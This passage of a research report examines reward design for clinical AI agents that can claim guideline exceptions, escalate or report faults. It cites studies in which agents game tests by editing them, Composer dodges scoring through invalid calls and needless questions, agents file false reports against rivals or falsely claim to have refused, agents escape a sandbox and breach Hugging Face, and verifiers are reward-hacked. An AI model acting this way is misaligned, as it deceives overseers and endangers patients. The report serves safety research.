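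At λ = 1 and e = 0.2, halving the weight of later rewards raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7. If claims earn nothing, the delay doesn't change the threshold, but it still slows learning. The arithmetic model at 1.25 times break-even kept answering because quick, reliable marking helped it improve in time. A clinical agent would get slower feedback, which would also depend on things outside its control, such as whether the patient took the tablets. Developers can avoid the wait by training on simulated patients or by having a verifier grade each decision immediately, but the agent then learns what the simulator or verifier rewards, which may differ from what helps patients.

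## What do AI agents do when given a way to report, decline or escalate?

In experiments so far, when AI agents gained nothing from reporting a problem, the reports they made were mostly honest, but they often failed to report at all. Agents have misused the same kinds of options when a false report or an unnecessary question helped them. Most of this evidence comes from outside medicine.

No published study appears to have directly tested how clinical agents use exceptions to guidelines. Such a test would train an agent with a reward, let it claim exceptions, and have someone else judge which patients warranted one. The nearest evidence comes from coding agents, simulated competitions, and clinical models that can escalate a case to a human.

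### A clinical agent that learned to ask less

The closest experiment is by Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*. They trained a small medical language model on simulated requests to renew a prescription. The model could ask about kidney function, side effects and other findings, losing 0.03 points per question. It then had to choose an action, such as approving, changing, denying or escalating the request. The reward depended on how well that action suited the patient's true level of risk, which the model could not see.

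After learning from worked examples, the model asked an average of 2.8 questions per case. Reinforcement learning then raised its average score from 0.32 to 0.43, but the model asked only 1.3 questions per case, and its score on high-risk patients fell from 0.20 to 0.03. The test included only seven high-risk patients, and the researchers trained the model only once. Even so, the result shows that a higher average score can hide worse decisions for the few high-risk patients.

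This experiment did not test exception claims, because the agent could not earn points just by claiming that a patient needed a doctor. The program calculated the reward using each patient's true risk.

Another of their experiments suggests that an agent may never learn to claim exceptions if its early training contains none. In a simulation of acute chest and abdominal pain, the researchers removed every high-risk patient from the worked examples. The model then never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no such choices to reinforce. Even when some high-risk examples remained, reinforcement learning did not reliably fix the problem.

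### Coding agents with faulty tests

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether a reporting tool would reduce cheating by coding agents. Eight models from five families attempted nine hard programming problems, each with faulty tests. Some tests rejected correct solutions, for example, and others contained a wrong reference answer. An agent could cheat to pass the tests, either by writing the expected answers directly into its program or by editing the test files.

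Gomez varied whether agents had a tool for reporting a problem to a human reviewer and whether they had a written policy that prohibited both kinds of cheating. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of the four combinations, for 360 runs per combination.

| What the agent had | Runs with cheating | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | No tool |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
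| Written policy | 9.7% | No tool |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating completely. The two that still cheated were Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated slightly more often with either the tool or the policy alone than with neither. A short prompt instruction against cheating, without the tool or the policy, reduced the overall cheating rate only to 16.9%.

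The agents did not seem to use reports to avoid work. They solved 50.6% of problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, according to checks that did not rely on the faulty tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported most often, in 53% of its runs with both measures, but it solved about as many problems as before. Its runs with a report were also longer than its other runs.

Of the 154 reports that agents filed, 153 named the real defect, and only two came from runs in which the agent also cheated. But all 720 runs with the tool involved a faulty test, and agents correctly reported the fault in only about 21% of them.

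Agents often noticed a problem without reporting it. A separate model read the agents' visible reasoning and code comments and found a concern about the tests in 44% of runs across all conditions, including the one with the short instruction. The agents mentioned such a concern in their submitted answers in only 12% of runs.

### Why 153 out of 154 is not a measure of honesty

Gomez offered the reporting tool only on problems with faulty tests. The study also included nine problems with sound tests, but agents didn't have the tool for those, so they couldn't report a sound test as faulty. The 99.4% accuracy therefore shows that agents could identify a defect when there was one, but not how often they would claim a defect when a problem was merely hard.

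If most tasks are sound, false reports could outnumber true ones even when agents rarely report a sound task. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are faulty, and agents report 21% of the faulty tasks and 2% of the sound ones. They would make about 11 true reports and 19 false ones.

The prompts also encouraged reporting, describing it as a normal part of responsible operation and "always preferable to gaming the tests". When agents had both the tool and the policy, the prompt added that escalating a task did not count as failing it. Gomez acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effect of having the tool from that of this advice.

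All nine problems came from one collection of programming tasks, and the rate of cheating without either measure ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% depending on the problem. The results may therefore not apply to other kinds of tasks. The more important limit for exception claims is that Gomez did not train the models or reward them for reporting. The tool confirmed receipt of each report without revealing whether it was right. The study shows how existing models used a new channel before training had given them any reason to misuse it.

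### Agents that should have stopped

Other researchers have also found that agents often fail to stop when they should. In *Agentic Abstention*, Luo, Wen and Wang (2026) gave 13 models tasks they could not complete, for example because an item they needed did not exist. According to Gomez, most of the models had an average abstention recall below 50%, meaning they stopped on fewer than half of the tasks where they should have. They were even less likely to stop as soon as the evidence warranted it.

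In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both how often agents act when they shouldn't and how often they fail to act when they should. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks, such as managing files or making a bank transfer. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task differed by a single detail that meant the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent that always acted, or always refused, would therefore get no pair completely right.

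On average, 17 models handled 80.6% of tasks correctly when they should have acted, but only 59.1% when they should have abstained. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both the act and abstain versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Some tasks that called for action required several steps that an agent could get wrong, so not every failure on them was due to excessive caution.

The agents failed to abstain in different ways. In 19.7% of the runs where they should have abstained, they went ahead without objecting. In another 17.8%, they avoided the harmful action but did not clearly refuse or ask for clarification, so the user might not realise that anything was wrong. In 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have refused. An exception channel could have the same problem, since an agent's statement that it withheld a drug is only useful if it matches the prescription record.

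In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had seen that reason and continued anyway.

### How well do clinical models escalate?

Studies have found that clinical models sometimes fail to escalate cases that need a doctor and sometimes escalate cases that don't. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 simulated tasks, including patient messages and calls to a nurse line. For each task, a model could answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate.

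The researchers tested five small open models and told them in the prompts that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one. The models still missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations and escalated fewer than 2% of the other cases. They often recognised a danger but chose a milder response than escalating. In one case, a doctor had requested potassium for a patient whose level was low that morning. A newer result was high, with a note questioning the sample. One model identified the danger but declined the task without alerting anyone.

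Zheng and colleagues then added a simple program that could override the model when the text contained certain warning phrases. Missed escalations fell to 12–24%, but unnecessary ones rose to 7–17%. The program depended on exact wording, so it recognised "shortness of breath" but not "dyspnea", the medical term for the same symptom. One of the researchers had decided the correct action for each task, and no clinician reviewed those decisions. Larger models might perform better.

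Other studies have found models that escalate too often. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared language models with physicians on decisions such as whether a patient needed a clinic visit. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

A single model can also make both errors. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) tested a model on 368 simulated outpatients. The model escalated 118 of the 120 patients who had a worrying medical history but symptoms that were deliberately made mild. It rated 24.6% of the other 248 as less urgent than the reference answer, mostly by moving routine cases from medium to low urgency.

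These error rates depend on who decides the right answer. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) evaluated an agent that monitored patients remotely. In 17 cases, the agent rated a patient at least two levels more urgent than most of the human graders did. Two physicians reviewed these cases again and agreed that 11 of the agent's ratings were justified, 6 were debatable and none was clearly wrong. A reviewer who treated the majority's ratings as correct would have counted all 17 as errors.

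Since January 2026, Utah has been piloting an AI system from Doctronic that renews patients' prescriptions for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the renewals as "guideline-based". According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot covers 192 drugs, and physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients.

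TechTarget reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6 of every 100 requests. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

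The 91% figure covers only the renewals, so it doesn't show how many of the escalated patients needed a doctor. The 28% escalation rate could be appropriate if many requests were complicated. The system could also have been escalating cases it could have handled, much as a British practice might claim exceptions for patients it could have treated.

### When asking a question avoids a penalty

The clearest example of training that taught an agent to misuse a safe option comes from Composer, a coding agent made by the company Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they trained it on real users' responses and found two ways it had learned to avoid low scores.

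At first, the developers discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because those tasks then didn't count against it. This closely resembles strategic exclusion, since a failed task dropped out of the training data much as a patient with an exception drops out of the denominator. The developers fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures.

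Composer also learned to put off risky edits to a program by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Some of these questions may have been useful, since a coding agent should ask when instructions are unclear. But the reward never pushed Composer back towards editing, and the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply if the developers had not noticed and changed the reward.

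The account is a company blog post, and it doesn't report how many of the questions were unnecessary. But the flaws in the reward were enough to make Composer evade its scoring, though nobody had instructed it to or trained it on examples of dishonest behaviour.

### False reports against competitors

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied a reporting channel that agents could use to harm one another. In their three simulations, agents competed for rewards and could report rivals for breaking the rules. In the simplest version, any report removed the accused agent from the competition, even if the report was false.

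Half the agents had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code, which earlier research had found can make a model misbehave more generally. The other half had received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. Neither set of examples was related to the simulations or to reporting.

In two simulations, agents competed to market products or to provide the most popular chatbot. The badly trained agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the others, and the system removed rule-abiding agents almost as quickly as rule-breaking ones. Some of the badly trained agents explicitly reasoned that a report could eliminate a competitor.

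In the third simulation, the agents fished in a shared lake, and the same kind of badly trained agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that these reports were also self-interested. An agent that shares a lake gains most by removing whoever overfishes, while an agent competing for customers benefits from removing any rival.

Instructions also influenced the agents. Agents told to win at all costs filed many false reports even in the fishing simulation, and they removed so many competitors that the simulation collapsed within three rounds.

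Ye and Steinhardt also tested ways to limit the abuse. Having a small model check each report improved results in all 12 combinations of simulation and agent type. Removing anyone whose report failed the check deterred abuse, but it also punished agents for honest mistakes. The most consistent method gave each agent a reputation score:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that passed the check, f is the number that failed, and k sets how heavily failures count. With k = 3, an agent starts at 0.67. One valid report raises its score to 0.75, one false report lowers it to 0.33, and two false reports lower it to 0.17. Reports from agents with low scores carry less weight. This method ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

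A similar score could give less weight to exception claims from doctors or agents who often make false ones. But it would need a check that can tell valid exceptions from false ones, or it might penalize a doctor with many frail patients.

### What happens when reporting earns a reward?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had been working on 898 cybersecurity tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had created. The company lists difficult tasks without a safe way out as one cause of the incident.

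OpenAI's response includes rewarding models during training when they correctly identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. OpenAI describes this as expanding existing graders, so it is already more than a proposal. It addresses a real problem, because training that rewards an agent only for completing an impossible task gives it a reason to cheat and no reason to report the fault.

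But rewarding reports could also make them less reliable. Gomez's agents got no reward for reporting, so a false report could not have raised their score. With a reward, an agent could learn to report difficult tasks as broken, just as it could learn to claim exceptions for difficult patients.

How often that happens would depend largely on the grader. Suppose that solving a task earns 1 point, an accepted report earns 0.5, and the grader wrongly accepts 40% of reports about sound tasks. A false report would then earn 0.2 points on average, more than attempting a task the agent had less than a 20% chance of solving.

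OpenAI says models must identify broken tasks correctly, but its post does not explain how a grader checks their reports. Checking would be easy for tasks that the company had broken on purpose. But OpenAI acknowledges that some of the cybersecurity tasks may have no known solution, and if an agent called one of those impossible, the grader would have no simple way to tell whether it was right. Rewarding requests for clarification carries a similar risk, because Composer learned to ask questions when that only avoided a penalty.

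A developer could train a clinical agent more safely on cases that a panel had already judged, because the grader could then penalize false exception claims. On other cases, the grader would have to score claims by how plausible they sounded.

### What separates honest use from misuse?

In these studies, agents made false claims mainly when doing so gained them something that honest work did not. False claims let Composer avoid penalties and let the badly trained agents in the marketing and chatbot simulations remove competitors. In the fishing simulation, where accurate reports served them better, similar agents behaved differently. The simulations differed in other ways, so this comparison cannot prove that the incentive caused the change.

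The agent's earlier training also matters. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, agents trained on good advice could also have gained from false reports, but they filed far fewer of them. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not then train these agents on the rewards from those simulations, and Composer shows that such training can create misuse by itself. Developers should therefore test an agent's honesty again after training it with an exception channel.

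The number of exceptions an agent claims is a poor guide to its honesty, as it is with doctors. A better test would compare its claims for patients who have a valid exception with its claims for patients who are merely difficult to treat. An honest agent would claim an exception for the 84-year-old but not for the man who forgets his tablets, even if both claims earned the same reward.

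## How should a rubric grade an answer that departs from a guideline?

A rubric can fairly grade an answer that departs from a guideline if the points depend on which decision the patient's record supports. Medical rubrics usually list fixed criteria, so a justified deviation loses points unless whoever wrote them foresaw it. Accepting alternative answers only partly solves this, because a criterion that accepts any reason for an exception also rewards false reasons.

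### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

HealthBench's criteria come from 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Medmarks* (2026). Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, report that there are 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and that a language model generated most of the conversations. Physicians wrote most of the criteria to apply to a single conversation each, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many, for example on recognising an emergency. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used part of HealthBench to grade Google's AI search summaries. About 70% of the criteria in that part described content an answer should include, and the rest described content it should avoid.

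Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets it. The score is then:

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

HealthBench Professional works the same way but uses 525 conversations that medical professionals started. It has 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation, so a single badly written criterion can decide much of a conversation's score.

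Suppose a physician writes this rubric for patients aged 80 or over with high blood pressure:

- Adds or increases a blood pressure drug: +6
- Plans to recheck the blood pressure, sitting and standing: +2
- Explains the benefits and risks to the patient: +2

For the 84-year-old who gets dizzy when she stands, an answer that adds a third drug and meets the other two criteria scores 10 out of 10, while one that withholds the drug because of her falls but meets the other two scores 4. The verifier applied the rubric correctly in both cases, because the second answer does fail the first criterion.

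HealthBench's physicians could avoid this problem, since they usually write criteria for a single conversation and could award the 6 points for withholding the drug. But they seldom write criteria that contradict a guideline. Kaul and Khurshid examined 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional and found 28 that contradicted the relevant guideline and another 67 on matters it did not cover. A criterion that agrees with a guideline may still allow exceptions, because some guidelines do.

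Kaul and Khurshid contrast this with large studies of real practice, in which doctors followed guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. They suggest that physicians who grade in the abstract may defer to documents instead of using their full expertise. Some of the difference must also come from poor care, which a rubric should not copy.

### How many criteria are too rigid?

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, asked language models to look for faults in the criteria themselves. GPT-5.4 labelled 65.4% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional "misaligned or rigid". The share was 55.9% when Dixit and Hosseini counted only criteria that a majority of five model judges flagged.

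These figures are weak evidence about guideline exceptions. The label covers unnecessarily strict requirements, but also criteria that grade the wrong objective or rest on a false assumption. Some strict criteria are correct, such as one requiring an answer to recommend sending a patient with a suspected heart attack to hospital.

The judges also disagreed about which criteria were faulty. The average kappa between pairs of judges was only 0.08 to 0.30 across the eight kinds of fault. The same models agreed much better (0.74 to 0.88) when they only had to decide whether an answer met a criterion. No physician checked the labels, and Dixit and Hosseini did not test whether rigid criteria change scores. The study therefore gives a reason to have clinicians examine the criteria, but not a reliable count of how many are too rigid.

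### Does it help to accept alternatives?

A rubric author who expects several good answers can write a criterion that requires "at least one of the following", which is the usual way to build flexibility into a rubric. Dixit and Hosseini tested how such criteria affect scores by splitting each one into separate criteria and dividing its points equally among them. If a 6-point criterion lists three alternatives, an answer that meets one of them earns 6 points before the split and 2 after it.

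The researchers then had the same model regrade the same answers. On conversations with at least one split criterion, average scores fell by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points, depending on which models answered and graded. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" instead raised scores by 18.9 points, because answers could now earn partial credit. These opposite changes are good evidence that the structure of the criteria caused them, since a grader that had only become harsher would have lowered scores in both cases.

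The effect on the whole benchmark was much smaller. When the researchers split both kinds of criteria and had the same grader mark six models, average scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points and the models' ranking did not change. A developer who only wants to compare models may not need to worry about this. But training depends on the score for each answer, so a change of 15.9 points could affect which behaviour it reinforces.

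Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing the requirements as separate criteria. That makes sense when a good answer could meet several of them, such as reviewing a patient's medicines and checking her standing blood pressure. It doesn't work for a guideline and its exception, because nobody can both add a drug and withhold it, so splitting them would give the right decision only half the points. Dixit and Hosseini accept that "at least one of" may be what an author intended, and that clinicians would have to decide which version measures quality better.

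But if a single criterion keeps the alternatives together, such as "adds a drug or gives a reason for not adding one", any reason earns full points. An agent could give the same reason for the 84-year-old and for the man who merely forgets his tablets.

### Can a rubric assume one correct answer?

OpenAI also asked physicians to judge whether models' answers met HealthBench's consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, covering 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

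The researchers divided the variation in the physicians' judgements into three parts. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for 2.4%, and differences between the criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was at the level of the individual case. That part includes chance and the fact that some answers meet a criterion and others don't, so it is not the share of cases that physicians disputed. In a separate analysis of disagreement, the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation.

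A developer therefore can't remove most of the disagreement by dropping a few unusual graders. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate changed by 0.06 percentage points. Rewriting the criteria in general terms probably wouldn't help much either, because most of the disagreement depends on how a particular answer fits a particular criterion.

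Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. These categories explained only about 3% of the variation, so adding information would not remove most disagreement. It would still help with the 84-year-old, because if the case left out her standing blood pressure, one physician might assume it was normal and another might worry about a fall.

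These physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, not which treatment was best, so the study can't show how often two treatments are equally defensible. It does show that a single label can be unreliable. In 94.1% of the cases only two physicians gave a judgement, so when they disagreed there was no majority. Scoring a disputed case as right or wrong may penalize a model for agreeing with one competent physician over another. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting disputed cases separately, which would also show developers where a penalty for an exception claim is least reliable.

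A grader can agree with physicians and still be wrong. Kaul and Khurshid looked at 5,105 HealthBench judgements about whether an answer was factually accurate. The two physician graders disagreed on 1,258 of them, about a quarter. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but its accuracy could have been anywhere from 66% to 100%, depending on who was right in the disputed cases.

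Rubrics can also demand more than good doctors would write. Physicians answered 285 cases from ClinConsensus, a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case. Other physicians judged that these answers met an average of 10.2 criteria, or 34%. The doctors may have been brief or left out things they considered obvious, so failing a criterion doesn't necessarily mean giving poor care.

### Where else could the criteria come from?

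In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (2025), Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues argue that HealthBench relies too heavily on expert opinion, which can build regional biases and individual doctors' habits into the scores. They propose basing rewards on specific versions of guidelines, with grades for the strength of the evidence. Anyone could then look up the source of a criterion and update the criterion when the guideline changed.

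Software can also write such criteria cheaply. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used it to produce 92 questions and 1,691 criteria from a US lung cancer guideline and related evidence. The criteria distinguish essential content from optional detail, and a critical safety error fails the whole answer. But only 7 of the 92 questions require a judgement that the evidence does not fully settle, and the software discards cases that the evidence doesn't support at all. The discarded cases probably include patients who need an exception.

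A larger benchmark has the same limitation. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and generated a conversation for each. Eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 recognised 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations but followed only 21.8% to 63.2%. This is evidence that a model can know a guideline without applying it. But every conversation describes a situation where the recommendation applies, so an agent that never made an exception could get a perfect score. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish good judgement from blind compliance.

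Patient-specific criteria come closer to what grading an exception requires. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, wrote templates for each stage of care for a cancer of the upper throat, then filled them in from the records of 405 patients, producing 17,688 criteria for 941 decisions. Each criterion uses only information available when the decision was due, which is necessary for judging a deviation fairly. The graders also record whether a model made an explicit error or left something out, a distinction that a pass-or-fail grade would hide.

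The main objection is the work involved. For ClinConsensus, physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case, including its rubric, and another 2 to 4 hours reviewing it. At that rate, 10,000 training cases would take 100,000 to 200,000 hours. Templates reduce the work, but if a template leaves out standing blood pressure, every rubric based on it will too.

Another solution is to state when a criterion applies. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links each medical criterion to a passage in its source. Software then checks whether the passage supports the criterion and flags an "applicability mismatch" if the evidence does not fit the patient. Physicians review each flag. This process could catch a rubric that required a third drug for the 84-year-old based on trials in people without her problem.

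Physicians agreed least about whether evidence applies to a patient. In a test of the grading, the kappa for individual physicians on these criteria was between 0.48 and 0.69. Stating the condition for departing from a guideline makes the reasoning visible, but it doesn't settle a dispute about that condition, and someone has to think of the condition before the patient arrives.

Kaul and Khurshid want AI developers to rely less on opinions and guidelines and more on what happened to real patients. One of their examples is a 28-year-old woman who was hospitalized nine times in a year for pancreatitis. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, outside its approved use, and the pancreatitis resolved. Kaul and Khurshid turned her case into a multiple-choice question and ran it through the automated checks that another team had used to build questions from drug labels. The model confirmed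 "ineffective" as the correct answer, because the label did not support using the drug for her. When they attached the published case report, the model chose "effective, with low certainty". A grader using an answer key based on the label would have penalized a departure that worked.

Outcomes could also show that a guideline is wrong for a whole group of patients, which checking answers against the guideline would not reveal. But developers have few existing tests that use outcomes. Of 789 studies that tested language models on tasks nominally involving treatment, 702 used guidelines or human opinion as the standard. Only 16 were reusable tests of treatment decisions that used real outcomes.

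However, one patient's outcome is a poor way to grade one decision. If the 84-year-old has a stroke next month, withholding the third drug may still have been right, and nobody can observe what would have happened if she had taken it. Trials solve this by comparing groups, but they report average effects and often exclude patients like her. Kaul and Khurshid accept these limits but argue that data on individual trial participants can support conclusions about subgroups. Outcomes therefore seem more useful for deciding which exceptions a rubric should allow than for scoring each answer.

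### A rubric for the 84-year-old

The rubric below combines patient-specific criteria with stated conditions. Before grading the answer, a clinician or program checks the patient's record for two findings:

1. The higher blood pressure number falls by at least 20 mmHg on standing, which is NICE's threshold.
2. The patient gets dizzy on standing or has fallen in the past year.

These findings determine which column applies, and each column has a maximum of 10 points. The points and the one-year limit are invented for illustration.

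| What the answer does | Both findings recorded (exception branch) | Standing reading recorded, but not both findings (compliance branch) | No standing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds or increases a drug | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| Claims an exception and correctly cites both findings | +6 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Claims an exception without that support | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Asks for a standing reading before deciding | 0 | 0 | +6 |
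| Plans to recheck the pressure, sitting and standing | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Explains the benefits and risks to the patient | +2 | +2 | +2 |

The last column keeps a missing measurement from being graded as a normal one. Without it, an answer would earn credit for giving the 84-year-old a third drug whenever nobody had measured her standing blood pressure.

The 84-year-old's record contains both findings. Suppose that three answers all plan a recheck and explain the benefits and risks, which earns each of them 4 points, but differ in what they decide:

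- Answer A adds a third drug.
- Answer B withholds it and cites the drop in pressure, the dizziness and the falls.
- Answer C withholds it "because of her age and frailty".

The table compares their scores with those from the fixed rubric and from a version that gives 6 points for either adding a drug or stating a reason not to.

| Answer | Fixed rubric | Drug or any reason | Rubric with branches |
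|---|---|---|---|
| A: third drug | 10 | 10 | −2 |
| B: supported exception | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| C: unsupported exception | 4 | 10 | 0 |

The fixed rubric scores the answer with the harmful drug highest and the two exceptions equally. Accepting any reason gives all three answers full points, and splitting that criterion into two worth 3 points each would give each answer 7. Only the rubric with branches ranks B first, followed by C and then A. C ranks above A because it spares the patient the drug, even though its reason is too vague to check.

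A and C rank differently only because the rubric allows negative scores. LiveMedBench, another medical benchmark that Dixit and Hosseini studied, raises negative scores to zero. If this rubric did the same, A and C would tie, and an agent would have no reason to prefer a vague exception to a harmful drug.

The case of the robust 81-year-old, whose blood pressure does not fall on standing, tests whether an agent is copying its reasons. An agent that reused Answer B for this patient would cite findings that the record doesn't contain and score 0, while adding the drug would earn 10. This test works only if the verifier compares each cited finding with the record. Zhang and colleagues found that prompts with a detailed checklist of what to cover improved models' decisions but made their answers less faithful to the record. An agent given the two findings that the rubric requires might likewise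 cite them even when they are not in the record.

This rubric can still mark down a justified deviation. If the 84-year-old had refused the drug, or had reacted badly to it before, an answer that gave only that reason would lose 4 points. A usable version would need branches for refusal and intolerance, and a clinician would need to review any reason the rubric didn't cover before the penalty applied.

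The 20 mmHg threshold also lets small differences between readings change the score. If her pressure had fallen by 18 mmHg, Answer B would have lost 4 points for its exception instead of earning 6, although two readings a few minutes apart can easily differ by 2 mmHg. For patients near the threshold, the rubric could accept either decision and award the points for correctly reporting the readings and weighing the risk of a fall against the risk of a stroke. Several physicians should decide which readings count as near the threshold, because one physician's cut-off could penalize a reasonable disagreement.

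## What happens when a model is trained against a clinical rubric?

In experiments so far, when models were trained against medical rubrics, their scores rose faster than the quality of their answers. With a weak verifier, scores kept rising after the answers had started to get worse. Some of the extra points came from verifiers crediting content that wasn't in the answers, and some came from rubrics that mostly reward adding content. Both problems could affect exception claims, but none of these experiments tested whether they do.

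### How a rubric becomes a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this formula to turn a verifier's decisions into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (points for desired criteria met + points for undesired criteria avoided) / total points, ignoring minus signs

Suppose the rubric for the 84-year-old who gets dizzy when she stands has three criteria:

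- Withholds the third drug and explains that her blood pressure falls on standing: +6
- Plans to recheck her blood pressure, sitting and standing: +2
- Adds or increases a blood pressure drug: −4

The total is 12 points. An answer that withholds the drug, gives the reason and plans a recheck earns (6 + 2 + 4)/12, or 1. Without the reason, the same answer earns (0 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.5. An answer that adds the drug and plans a recheck earns 2/12, or 0.17.

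These experiments used GRPO, which scores each answer against its group's average. Suppose a group contains two answers of the first kind and one of each of the others. The average reward is 0.67, and the answer without a reason scores below that, so training makes it less likely. If the verifier wrongly credits that answer with the first criterion, its reward rises to 1 and the average rises to 0.79. Training then reinforces it as strongly as the two answers that gave the reason.

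### Points that a stronger panel rejected

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They ran the training twice in each field, changing only the verifier, with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, as the weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of three more capable models that had no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results. On medical answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong one on 92.1%.

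Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited since the previous check and calculated what share of them the whole panel rejected.

| Field | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Larger models had the same problem. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

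The 65% is a share of new points only, so it can rise because the model runs out of real improvements, even if the verifier makes no more errors than before. The training did help at first, judging by the panel's scores. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

The panel could also be wrong. On a separate set of answers graded by medical experts, its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100 for agreement with the experts. The strong verifier's score of 80.2 was also in that range, so some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's mistakes. The weak verifier scored lower, at 76.3, so the difference between the two verifiers is more believable than either rate alone.

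The results were similar on HealthBench, with different rubrics and a different grader, GPT-4.1. On 1,000 of its conversations, the untrained model scored 0.214. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by another team that included Scale AI researchers, reports the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. The team also used GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier. That verifier's score for the model on a harder part of HealthBench rose to 72%, while a stronger verifier's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined.

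### How a verifier could credit a claim without its reason

From the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training verifier credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. They had one language model describe what went wrong in each case and another sort the descriptions. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same.

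The last column of the table applies each error to the first criterion in the example, which requires both withholding the drug and explaining why. This column is inference, because the researchers did not study exception claims.

| Error | Share of cases | What the verifier does | Answer it might credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Accepts one part of a requirement that has several | "I would not add a third drug." |
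| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | Fills in missing content from the context | "Given her history, I would not add a third drug." |
| Right topic, wrong claim | 29.4% | Accepts related content in place of the required claim | "I would not add a third drug, because older people often get side effects." |

The first answer gives a decision but no reason. When checking the second, the verifier could supply the drop in blood pressure itself, because it has also read the case. The third gives a reason, but it would apply equally to the robust 81-year-old who needs the drug.

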